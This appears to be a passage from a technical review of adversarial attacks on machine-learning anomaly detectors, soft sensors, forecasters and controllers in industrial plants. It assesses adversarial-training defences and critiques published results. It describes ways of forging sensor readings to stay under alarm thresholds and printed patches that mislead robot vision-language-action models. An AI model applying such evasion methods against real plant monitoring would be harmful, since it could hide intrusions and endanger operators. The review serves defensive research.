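Some detectors predict the next readings from the last few and measure how far the real readings deviate. Others, called autoencoders, compress the readings into a few numbers, reconstruct the readings from those numbers, and measure the error. Both learn from normal operation and raise an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. A classifier learns from records labelled "normal" or "attack", so it works best on attacks like those in its training data. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) notes that modelling normal behaviour can reveal unknown attacks but generally raises more false alarms than matching known attack signatures.

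Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used prediction for the SWaT water plant. A recurrent network reads 12 seconds of data and predicts the next second. For each sensor, the detector keeps a running sum of the errors:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + d_i - c),$$

where $d_i$ is the predicted reading minus the actual one and c is a small allowance for ordinary error. A second sum tracks errors in the other direction. Suppose c is 0.5 mm and the alarm limit is 50 mm. If a forged tank level differs from the prediction by 3 mm every second, the sum grows by 2.5 mm a second and reaches the limit after 20 seconds. A detector that looked at each error separately, with a threshold of 5 mm, would never react.

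### Training with few recorded attacks

When the training data contain only normal records, adversarial training protects a detector against forced false alarms but not against attempts to hide attacks. It may make attacks easier to hide, because a network that accurately reconstructs altered readings could also accurately reconstruct the readings from a real intrusion.

With some recorded attacks, the training can cover concealment too. Let s(x) be the detector's anomaly score, T its alarm threshold and m a safety margin, and let $(a)_+$ be a if it is positive and zero otherwise. A suitable loss is

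$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal } x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big(s(x+\delta) - T + m\big)_+\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack } z}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big(T + m - s(z+\delta)\big)_+\Big].$$

The first term pushes the scores of altered normal records below the threshold, and the second pushes those of altered attack records above it. The weight λ keeps normal records from dominating the loss, since they outnumber attack records by about seven to one in the SWaT test data. If every record counted equally, training could reduce the loss most easily by raising fewer alarms, as in the earlier example with rare faults.

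SWaT's roughly 54,600 attack records also come from only a few dozen attacks, so all the records from one attack should go in either the training set or the test set, as with fault runs. If a plant has no recorded attacks, its engineers could create artificial ones by adding offsets to some sensors' readings, freezing the readings or replaying old data. COBRA's results with artificial defects make this worth trying, but the detector might then learn to recognise only those kinds of tampering.

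### Fourteen detectors under attack

In FEVA-ICS, Ghosh and colleagues tested ten detectors on SWaT and four on BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network with 44 variables. Their main attack needs no knowledge of the model. It shifts related sensors together by 1% of their range, within valid limits, and holds the shift over a batch of consecutive readings. It then keeps the change that causes the most errors.

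The attack is designed to hide attack records and raise false alarms on normal ones, so an accuracy of 0 means the detector misclassified every record. The table shows eight of the detectors. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: attacked | Attack records detected: clean | Attack records detected: attacked |
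|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.997 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.985 | 0 | 98% | 0% |
| Network with filtered signals | SWaT | 0.978 | 0.67 | 85% | 98% |
| SVM | SWaT | 0.960 | 0.12 | 85% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.84 | 0.50 | 85% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.84 | 0 | 85% | 0% |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.68 | 0.002 | 51% | 0% |
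| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.67 | 0.26 | 59% | 37% |

The SVM labelled every record an attack, so its accuracy of 0.1214 is just the share of attack records in the data. That result is not evidence of robustness, although Ghosh and colleagues credit both the SVM and the filtered network with some.

The filtered network was much better at the most important task, detecting attacks, than its accuracy suggests. It still detected 98% of the attack records, but its precision fell to 0.27 because it also flagged about 37% of the normal records. Some of those alarms would be useful in practice, because someone was forging the readings. The filter smooths each signal over 101 seconds, while the attack chooses a new shift every 60 seconds on SWaT, so successive shifts may partly cancel. An attack that changes more slowly might get through, so the network needs to be tested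 against an adaptive attack before a plant relies on it.

The exact zeros also need checking. For the convolutional network to score 0, one small shift must have reversed all 60 decisions in every batch. That is possible if the detector relies on very fine detail, but surprising for a network that was 99.7% accurate. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether changes made to fool one detector would fool another. Changes made for a decision tree fooled the convolutional network in only 12.14% of cases, which they interpret as poor transfer. But 12.14% is again the share of attack records, so the network probably labelled every record normal, which would mean the transferred changes hid every attack.

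### The two hardened models

Only two of the 14 detectors use adversarial training, a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree, and neither is a neural network. The naive Bayes classifier describes each feature by an average and a spread for each class and treats the features as independent evidence. The decision tree compares features with set values, one after another. Neither model learns by gradient steps. Adversarial training for such models usually means adding altered records to the training data and refitting, but the paper doesn't describe how the researchers generated the records or how often they refitted the models.

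Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes under attack from 0.50 to 0, but both versions missed every attack. The 0.50 without adversarial training came entirely from normal records that the model labelled correctly. The two versions have identical accuracy, precision and recall on clean data. If the training barely changed the model, the same attack should have produced nearly the same result on both, so either the models differ in a way that the clean figures don't show or the table contains a mistake.

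The hardened decision tree kept an accuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary tree, but this was still too low to be of much use. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 75% of the altered normal records and only 37% of the altered attack records, so an alarm was less likely during an attack than at other times. Even without tampering, both trees were less accurate than a detector that labelled every record normal, which would score about 0.90 on BATADAL.

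These two models show that adversarial training can fail to protect a simple classifier, but not how it would affect a neural network, which can change its internal features in response to new attacks in every batch. The obvious experiment is to train the convolutional network with PGD, give each sensor a perturbation budget of 1% of its range, and repeat the same black-box attack.

Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Anthi and colleagues (2021) attacked a random forest and J48, a kind of decision tree, on data from a power grid and used adversarial training as a defence. Neither model is a neural network, so the result can't settle the question for neural detectors either.

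### A second model to spot tampering

Jia and colleagues left the detector unchanged and trained a second model to recognise altered data. They worked with SWaT and with WADI, a testbed that distributes water to consumer tanks. Their attack uses the detector's gradient and changes sensor readings by 1% or 10%. In some tests it also changes the reported states of valves and pumps.

Changing the sensor readings alone by 1% reduced the detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 52.4% on SWaT and from 71.4% to 52.9% on WADI. The SWaT detector's precision and recall imply that it then flagged about half of the normal records and half of the attack records, roughly as random guessing would. The result on unaltered data was probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm limits using attack data.

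The largest reported drop in accuracy, from 89.4% to 28.8% on SWaT, is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different mixtures of records. Jia and colleagues recalculated which records counted as attacks after each alteration. Calculated from the published scores, the share of attacks was about 60% in the unaltered records but only about 11% after the largest alteration.

The defence used a neural network and a random forest, both trained on equal amounts of original and altered data. On SWaT, the network trained on 1% sensor changes also recognised 10% changes with 99% accuracy. When trained on 10% changes, however, it scored 50% on 1% changes, which is what a model scores on balanced data if it classifies everything as genuine. The random forest trained on 1% sensor changes reached 99% on all four kinds of alteration. On WADI, the forest reached at least 99% whichever kind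 it was trained on.

An engineer who wants such a tamper detector should therefore include the smallest changes that can do harm. The study did not attack the second model, and an intruder who knew about it could try to fool both. The test set was also balanced, whereas almost every record in a plant is genuine. If the 1% error rate applied equally to both classes, the tamper detector alone would raise false alarms for more than 14 minutes a day.

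### Changing the score or the threshold

A defence can also change how an autoencoder scores a record. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who disguises physical attacks on a testbed as normal operation, and adds two defences to an ordinary autoencoder. One adjusts the compressed representation of each record to improve the reconstruction, and the other, according to Ghosh and colleagues, gives the features different weights. Ghosh and colleagues describe the improvement in both detection and robustness as significant. A fair test has to use attacks that take the extra adjustment into account.

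Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, change only the alarm thresholds. Their detectors for the Tennessee Eastman process predict five critical readings, such as reactor pressure, from 36 other measurements and nine control signals. They use "adversarial regression" to mean the attacker's problem of pushing a critical reading as far as possible from its true value without triggering any alarm.

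Suppose a linear model predicts a pressure reading, and an alarm sounds when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 20 kPa. The model gives a weight of 0.5 to a second gauge, which the attacker can shift by 30 kPa. If the prediction was exact before the attack, the attacker can falsify the pressure by up to 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 kPa without setting off the alarm. Halving the threshold reduces this to 25 kPa but causes more false alarms.

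Ghafouri and colleagues look for the best thresholds by assuming that the attacker will see them and respond. Their algorithm lowers the threshold on the sensor where a hidden attack does the most damage. It then raises the threshold where an attack does the least damage, to keep the total number of false alarms about the same, and repeats. In tests on the linear detectors, this substantially reduced the effect of hidden attacks without adding false alarms. The tests started from one false alarm an hour, which many control rooms would find too frequent.

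This is a minimum over a maximum, like adversarial training, but it adjusts a few thresholds instead of the weights. A plant can apply it to an existing detector and undo it easily. The predictions limit how much it helps, because no threshold can remove the 15 kPa that the attacker gains through the second gauge.

### Do simple physical models resist evasion?

In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) suggest that detectors may not need adversarial training if they learn the physical links between sensors. They took 18 SWaT attacks with forged readings and used the detector's gradients to search for versions that would cause the same damage while staying below the alarm threshold.

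The search succeeded on one attack meant to drain the tank when a small convolutional network monitored a single tank level. When the model included one more variable, the altered reading no longer drained the tank. Autoencoders behaved the same way. The search failed in every experiment when changes to the scaled inputs were limited to 0.05.

The explanation is plausible because, in this threat model, the controller and the detector receive the same forged reading, which has to look normal to the detector and still make the controller do something harmful. Jia and colleagues' results partly fit this. After 1% changes to the sensor readings, their detector still flagged 53% of the attack records, so an intruder would not have gone unnoticed for long.

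Other evidence limits the claim. In Erba and colleagues' attack, the forged readings only had to fool the detector, and changing the readings of a few sensors was enough to hide most intrusions. Ghafouri and colleagues let the forged readings reach the controllers too, but still found effective hidden attacks. Their attacker searched for the most harmful change that would stay hidden, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide large forgeries that already existed. Small errors can do damage if a controller keeps acting on them.

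FEVA-ICS seems to contradict the claim directly, because it cites the later version of Kravchik and Shabtai's paper as the source of the convolutional network that fell to 0. But the two detectors are probably quite different. The original predicts normal readings and scored 0.87 on SWaT by F1, which combines precision and recall. The FEVA-ICS version outputs a label and has an F1 score of 0.99, which suggests it learned from labelled attacks. The benchmark also doesn't check whether the forged readings would still cause physical damage.

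Simplicity by itself offers little protection, as the naive Bayes model and the decision tree show. Linear models may be harder to exploit, since Ghafouri and colleagues found their neural networks more accurate than linear regression but often much easier to exploit. Rules written by engineers also help. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, a set of 23 rules, such as "if the tank is low, the inlet valve must open within 12 seconds", caught 88% of the altered records. But when the attacker also adjusted the reported actuator states to satisfy the rules, the rules raised no alarm and the neural detector's accuracy was only 39.6%.

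Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that they used recorded data and could not check how the real plant would respond. A plant's operators could reasonably start with a small model that covers several linked sensors, then attack it from each position in the threat model. If the model fails, adversarial training is one possible remedy, along with protecting the sensors that the attack depends on.

### From false positives to alarms

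A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so each additional percentage point of false positives adds 864 seconds, or 14.4 minutes, of false alarms a day. The scores on clean data in FEVA-ICS imply about three minutes of false alarms a day for the convolutional network and 21 minutes for the random forest. The naive Bayes model would raise false alarms for 3.8 hours a day, so no plant would use it even if adversarial training made it robust.

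The number of separate alarms depends on how the errors cluster. If the 864 seconds were independent errors, requiring three in a row would reduce them to about one alarm every 12 days. Real errors tend to cluster, for example while a pump starts. If each episode lasts 30 seconds, there are about 29 false alarms a day, and the three-second rule removes none of them. Kravchik and Shabtai choose the threshold and the required duration together to keep the number of false alarms on validation data below a fixed limit. A longer duration removes more false alarms, but it delays the detection of real attacks and lets an attacker avoid the alarm by briefly lowering the score before the required duration is reached.

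Precision on a test set gives a misleading picture of the burden of false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attack seconds and 1% of normal seconds. On SWaT, where attacks make up 12% of the test records, 93% of the seconds it flags would be real attacks. In a plant with one ten-minute attack a year, the figure would be 0.17%.

If an operator needs five minutes to check each of the 29 extra alarms, the work takes 2.4 hours a day. At €30 an hour, it costs about €26,000 a year. Suppose the plant expects one hidden attack in 20 years, and adversarial training raises the chance of detecting it from zero to 50%. The extra alarms are worth their cost only if detecting the attack prevents more than about €1.05 million of damage. This estimate assumes that operators still take the alarms seriously after 20 years of false ones.

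A fair comparison therefore uses the same false alarm rate for both detectors. The engineer can raise the hardened detector's threshold until it produces as many false alarms per day on clean data as the ordinary detector, then count how many separate attacks each detector catches, with and without adversarial changes.

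## Soft sensors, forecasts and learned controllers

Soft sensors and forecasters have no class boundary for an attacker to cross. The attack is therefore the permitted change that causes the largest output error, and adversarial training minimises the average of that error squared:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

PGD needs to run twice here, once to raise the model's output and once to lower it, keeping the larger error. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so a single run on the squared error can't move from a record that the model estimates exactly. If the estimate is slightly too high, that run pushes it higher, even where pushing it down would do more harm. A forecaster's inputs are past readings and its targets are future ones, so the attack must alter only the past readings. *Adversarial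 Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) fine-tunes its forecaster on attacked inputs with clean targets.

An attacker may not want the largest error, because an absurd estimate would reveal the attack. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes untargeted attacks from semi-targeted ones, which push the output into a chosen range, and targeted ones, which make it follow a chosen curve. Training against the largest error limits all three, because no permitted attack can move the output further from the truth.

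### A linear soft sensor

Suppose a soft sensor estimates a product's impurity, in per cent, from three scaled readings with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. Its estimate is 2.05% and the true value is 2.00%. With ε = 0.1, the attacker raises the first and third readings and lowers the second, which adds 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16 to the estimate. The error grows from 0.05 to 0.21. In general, for a clean error $e$,

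$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \big|e + w^{\top}\delta\big| = |e| + \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

If each sensor has its own budget, the last term becomes $\sum_j \varepsilon_j |w_j|$. Training on this loss favours small weights. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) notes that linear adversarial training behaves much like the lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods that shrink weights. A linear sensor doesn't need PGD either. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) turns the training problem into a series of weighted ridge regressions.

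The sum of the absolute weights also limits how well the sensor can follow the process. If a real change moves each reading by at most 0.2, the estimate can move by at most 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. Halving the weights halves the attacker's effect to 0.08, but the sensor then reports a real rise of 0.32 as 0.16. Even without an attack, the estimate is off by 0.16, which is as much as an attacker could have shifted it before the weights were halved.

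Let m be the distance of the true impurity from its average. If a sensor that was otherwise exact had all its weights multiplied by k, between 0 and 1, its worst error would be

$$(1-k)\,|m| + k\,\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

Shrinking the weights helps only when the attacker can move the estimate further than the real process moves. In a plant that holds the impurity within 0.05 of its average, the attacker can move the estimate by 0.16, which is more than the impurity ever moves. The best k is then zero, and the sensor always reports the average. Such a sensor would score well under any attack but be useless when something went wrong. The training data therefore need to include start-ups, product changes and upsets, and the engineer should measure the error during those periods separately.

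Non-linear models face a similar limit. If two real states lie within 2ε of each other in every reading and their true values differ by D, an attack can make any model wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. For states 0.2 apart in every reading and 0.32 apart in impurity, this minimum error is 0.16, which the linear sensor already achieves.

Early stopping matters for ordinary regression networks too. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) trained such a network on a small data set of car fuel consumption and found that robustness peaked considerably earlier in training than accuracy on clean data.

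### A fuel sensor with a known worst case

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) provides the most trustworthy numbers for a soft sensor. Its network estimates the fuel injected in a car engine from a series of readings of one sensor and a single reading of another. The paper limits perturbations to 1% for the first sensor and 0.1% for the second, based on observed noise. The network has only 32 hidden neurons, so an exact solver could find the true worst case for all 1,000 test records in 15 to 20 minutes.

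The robust network was trained using proven lower and upper limits on its output for each record, rather than PGD examples. The training loss was the squared error at whichever limit was further from the true value. The table gives the mean relative error in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6 | 8.8 | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| With random noise added | 6.8 | 7.9 | 33.4 | 35.1 |
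| Worst-case limits | 10.8 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Worst-case limits, large quantities only | 6.5 | 8.2 | 34.3 | 35.6 |

PGD came within two percentage points of the true worst case every time, which is good evidence that the attack works on small regression networks. Random noise was again a poor substitute for adversarial training. But if the sensor will only ever be exposed to random noise, the standard network is better, at 8.8% against 10.9%.

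The last row shows a way to gain robustness with less loss of clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues applied the robust loss only to the upper two fifths of the range, because errors matter more at large fuel quantities. In the top fifth, this network had a clean error of 2.8% and a worst-case error of about 9%. The fully robust network had the same worst-case error but a clean error of 6.8%. A plant could likewise apply the robust loss only to the part of a range where a wrong estimate is dangerous.

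### Soft sensors in process plants

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (Kong and Ge, 2022) designs attacks that act directly on the sensor's output, and argues that they are better hidden and more likely to trick technicians into a wrong operation.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, tested a defence on a soft sensor for silicon crystal growth. The sensor uses eight readings, such as heater power and crystal diameter, to estimate the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient where it forms. The attacker trains a surrogate model and changes the inputs, which are scaled from 0 to 1, in 20 steps of 0.0025. The attack keeps the false estimate close to the output of a physical model because operators would check the sensor against that model.

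Guo and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with a domain-adaptive version, which uses the domain-adversarial technique to learn features that a second network cannot use to tell attacked records from clean ones. The table gives the mean absolute error in thousandths.

| Test records | Undefended | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
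| Attack used in training | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Kong and Ge's attack | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Another attack (RNAA) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

After ordinary adversarial training, the sensor performed worse on clean data than the undefended sensor did under attack, which no plant would accept. The domain-adaptive sensor looks far better, but its robustness to RNAA barely improved.

The ordinary version's error is also half as large under attack as it is without one, which is impossible under a worst-case attack on the same records. The researchers generated the adversarial examples once, on a surrogate of the undefended sensor, so the hardened sensor probably learned to subtract that attack's usual shift. They did not generate new attacks against the hardened sensors, and the domain-adaptive result needs that test before a plant relies on it.

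*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same university, combines two defences for a soft sensor that estimates how far heat deforms a rotor. A detector rejects records with large changes and caught 98% to 99% of them. An adversarially trained sensor handles the small changes that the detector misses. Under one small attack, the mean absolute error was 0.042 without a defence, 0.031 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.020 with the new scheme. On clean records, the errors were 0.034, 0.036 and 0.035 respectively.

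Small attacks are harder to detect, but here they raised the undefended sensor's error by only about a fifth, so the division makes sense. However, the new scheme's error under attack is again well below its clean error, which suggests that this test didn't find the worst case either.

Most of the evidence on remaining-life models, which estimate how long a machine can run before it fails, concerns attacks. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (2020) made adversarial examples on a convolutional network and fed them to a recurrent one. The multi-step attack produced a root mean square error of 24.1, about twice the 12.2 produced by FGSM. The paper tested no defence. *DODEM* (2023), a defence for industrial sensor data, uses an attack detector to choose between standard training and adversarial retraining. This avoids losing accuracy when there is no attack. It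 reports robustness up to 64.6% better than standard training, but an attack that the detector misses reaches the unprotected model.

### Wind and load forecasts

Heinrich and colleagues tested two wind-power forecasters. A convolutional network predicts output for all of Germany from weather maps, and a recurrent network predicts output for single wind farms. The attacker can change each forecast wind speed by about 0.5 m/s, and both training and testing used 100-step PGD. Errors are given as root mean square error in per cent of installed capacity.

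| Forecast | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.2 | 46.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Single farms | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 |

The researchers calculated that a change of 0.5 m/s should never alter a turbine's output by more than 10% of its rated power. The national network's error rose by 41 points, so it had learned a response that no turbine could produce. Adversarial training removed most of the increase. The farm network never had this problem, probably because it has far fewer inputs. It uses eight wind speeds for its entire forecast, whereas the national network uses 42,500 for each hour it predicts, and small changes to that many inputs add up.

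Training on untargeted attacks also helped against targeted ones. Heinrich and colleagues score robustness from 0 to 1 by how little the error grows and how far the forecast stays from the attacker's goal. The national network scored at most 0.10 before adversarial training and at least 0.46 afterwards.

If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, adversarial training should be worthwhile for the national network once attackers alter about 2.5% of its forecasts, according to the earlier break-even formula. For the farm network, the threshold is about 52%, so adversarial training isn't worth doing. Even for the national network, training adds one percentage point of error in normal operation, which is about 0.6 GW of Germany's 2021 wind capacity of 63.9 GW.

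Load forecasts predict how much electricity customers will use. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows how a falsified forecast could leave too little generation running, forcing the operator to cut customers off. According to *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), adversarial training makes load forecasts more robust but less accurate, as it does wind forecasts.

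An attacker may find it easier to block data than to falsify it. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) let the attacker block any of six weather inputs, which the operator then replaces with an average or a zero. Their training loss adds the clean error to the errors from the blocking patterns that raise and lower the forecast most. Blocking more than three inputs rarely did further harm.

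They found the worst pattern with an exact solver, which took about half an hour per pass through the training data before they ran it in parallel. But six inputs have only 64 possible patterns, and trying them all on a network this small would take seconds. Trying every pattern is impossible with dozens of inputs, and *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) uses a greedy search instead. This kind of adversarial training is easier to justify than most because it also prepares the forecaster for ordinary sensor failures.

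### What feedback does to an error

A controller's output changes the process, and the process produces the next readings. Suppose a tank's level is h millimetres from its setpoint, the attacker adds b to the level reading, and the controller corrects a fraction k of the deviation it sees in each cycle:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - k\,(h_t + b_t).$$

With k = 0.5 and a constant false offset of 10 mm added to the level reading, the real level moves to −5, −7.5 and −8.75 mm and settles at −10 mm, so the final error is the same size as the offset.

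With k = 1.8, the controller overcorrects. The loop is still stable, and a constant error of +10 mm in the reading still brings the level to −10 mm. But if the attacker alternates the error between +10 and −10 mm in time with the loop's own swings, the level eventually swings 90 mm either way. Each level is a weighted sum of all the earlier errors, so the largest deviation is again ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for any k up to 1, and 9 for k = 1.8.

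A real disturbance to the process, such as an unmeasured inflow, gives a different result. The table shows the largest deviation each attacker can cause.

| k | False readings of up to 10 mm | Pushes of up to 2 mm per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 0.5 | 10 mm | 4 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 2 mm |
| 1.8 | 90 mm | 10 mm |

A controller trained only against false readings could end up at either 0.1 or 1.0, because both do equally well in the middle column. At 0.1, it would handle real disturbances ten times worse than at 1.0.

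Without feedback, small errors accumulate. If a controller balances the flow into and out of a tank with a 2 m² cross-section using only flow meters, a false 0.1 m³/h in one reading changes the level by 50 mm an hour, or 1.2 m a day. One level sensor that the attacker can't reach would let the loop correct this.

### An opponent that pushes

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for each result. Training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, add a second network that disturbs the system:

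1. Decide where the opponent may push and how hard.
2. Hold the opponent fixed and train the controller to raise the total reward.
3. Hold the controller fixed and train the opponent to lower it.
4. Repeat both steps, then discard the opponent and keep the controller.

Pinto and colleagues treat errors in the simulator as extra forces on the system. A controller trained against well-chosen forces should cope better when the real process differs from the simulated one. For a plant, this may be a stronger reason to use the method than defence against attacks, because every simulator has errors and few plants face an attacker.

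Adversarial training can fail to converge. If the opponent always pushes right, the controller learns to lean left. The opponent then switches sides, and the two may keep adapting to each other indefinitely. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work that found instability even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs, a problem that ordinary control theory can solve exactly. An engineer should therefore keep several past opponents and test the controller against all of them.

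Tests should also include stronger forces than those used in training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trained controllers with forces limited to 2.5 or 5 units, depending on the task, and tested them with forces of up to 6.

### An opponent that falsifies readings

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes an attacker who changes the controller's observations but not the process itself. In each cycle, the attacker replaces the true state with a false one within the perturbation budget, the controller chooses an action based on the false state, and the simulator applies that action to the true state. The reward also depends on the true state. One of the paper's attacks picks the false state that changes the action most. A matching defence penalises that change during training, as TRADES does for a classifier's outputs.

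The largest change in one action isn't always the most harmful. In the tank with k = 1.8, false readings of +10 and −10 change the valve equally, so nothing in this attack favours alternating between them, and it may cause a deviation of 10 mm instead of 90 mm. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too. The attacker's reward is the controller's loss over the whole run, so it can learn when to send each false reading. Training alternates between the two networks, as in Pinto and colleagues' scheme, and has the same difficulty converging.

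An intruder could also alter the controller's commands on their way to the valves. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020) addresses this by training against tampered actions. The three kinds of training protect against different threats, so the choice between them should depend on the threat model.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, calls adversarial training an effective defence for controllers of simulated power grids and says it can directly address tampering with commands in industrial control. The basic experiments use systems very different from plant equipment. Pinto and colleagues' include a simulated pendulum on a cart and a one-legged hopping robot, which respond within fractions of a second and can fall over thousands of times without damage. A reactor may take an hour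 to respond, its valves stick, and its simulator is far less accurate. A high reward on the hopping robot is a reason to try the method on a plant simulator, but it is very little evidence of how the method would perform in the plant.

### Robots that follow instructions

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. An attacker can interfere with the model just by placing a printed patch in the camera's view. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) compute patches that distort the network's internal description of the image and weaken its link to the instruction. Their defence fine-tunes the part of the network that processes images until clean and attacked images produce similar descriptions.

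Repeating adversarial fine-tuning for every task takes a lot of work. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) record how it changes a network's weights on several source tasks, then add the average change to the weights of a robot's network trained for another task. Changes that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens the average (two perpendicular changes of length 1 have an average of length 0.71), so the method restores its length. This approach needs no adversarial examples for the new task.

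In trials with a physical PiPER robot arm, this raised the average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, so the arm still failed more than half the time. Most of the work on controllers lacks tests on real equipment. Removing the patch may not end the problem. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies effects that persist afterwards. In a production cell, for example, an arm might knock a part off its fixture and then be unable to complete the task even with a clear view.

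## Keeping a hardened model valid in a plant

A robust accuracy figure applies to the network, sensors and process as they were at the time of the test. All three change in operation, so the figure can become wrong without any visible sign.

### How robustness wears away

Drift often reduces robustness before it reduces clean accuracy. In the two-sensor example, the classifier with weights (2, −1) has a margin of 0.8 when the readings are (0.5, 0.2). An attacker with ε = 0.1 can reduce that margin by 0.3. If the first sensor slowly drifts down by 0.3, the readings become (0.2, 0.2) and the margin falls to 0.2. The label is still right, so nobody notices a problem, but the same attacker can now flip it.

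Replacing a sensor can change the budget as well. Suppose engineers trained a network to resist pressure changes of 0.8σ when σ was 10 kPa, or 8 kPa. After fitting a new transmitter, they recalculate the scaling from a quiet month in which σ was 5 kPa, but keep the old weights. The network now resists changes of only about 4 kPa, but the attacker can still forge a change of 8 kPa.

A new product or operating point produces readings that were not in the training data. Adversarial training lowers the loss around the training records, so it gives little assurance about records far from them. The attacker's access can also change, for example when a new wireless transmitter or remote-maintenance link exposes a signal whose budget had been zero.

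### What happens to robust image models

The largest measurements of this effect come from photographs. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust networks on images that differed from their training data, either because they came from other collections or because they had been altered with noise, blur, fog or low contrast. With the same kind of attack as in training, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained under L∞, 20 points for those trained under L2, and 27 points on ImageNet.

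The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent. HAT is a training method from 2022.

| Network | Clean: original images | Clean: changed images | Attacked: original images | Attacked: changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, generated training images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 |
| Single-step training, random start | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |

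The best network kept 82% of its clean accuracy on the changed images but only 63% of its robust accuracy. An engineer who monitors only clean accuracy will therefore underestimate the loss of robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the most robust networks lose the most when the data changes. The network in the first row did lose more robust accuracy than the one in the last row, 26 percentage points against 18, but the last network lost a slightly larger proportion, keeping 58%. Robust accuracy on the original data is still a sensible basis for choosing a network, and it predicted robust accuracy on the new data well under many of the changes.

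Some losses were much larger than the average. Networks lost 30 points in fog and 32 at low contrast. A fading lamp or a dirty lens also reduces contrast, so cleaning an inspection camera may improve robustness more than another round of training. Under one kind of random noise, HAT lost 46 points, while the average network lost nine. Larger networks, extra data and data augmentation gave little or no protection against the changes.

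Work on sound recordings is more encouraging. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training can improve accuracy on changed data, and that networks trained with PGD or TRADES stayed robust in unseen domains. This need not contradict the less encouraging result, because a hardened network can lose a third of its robust accuracy and still beat an ordinary one. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that how to analyse the problem in a principled way is still an open question.

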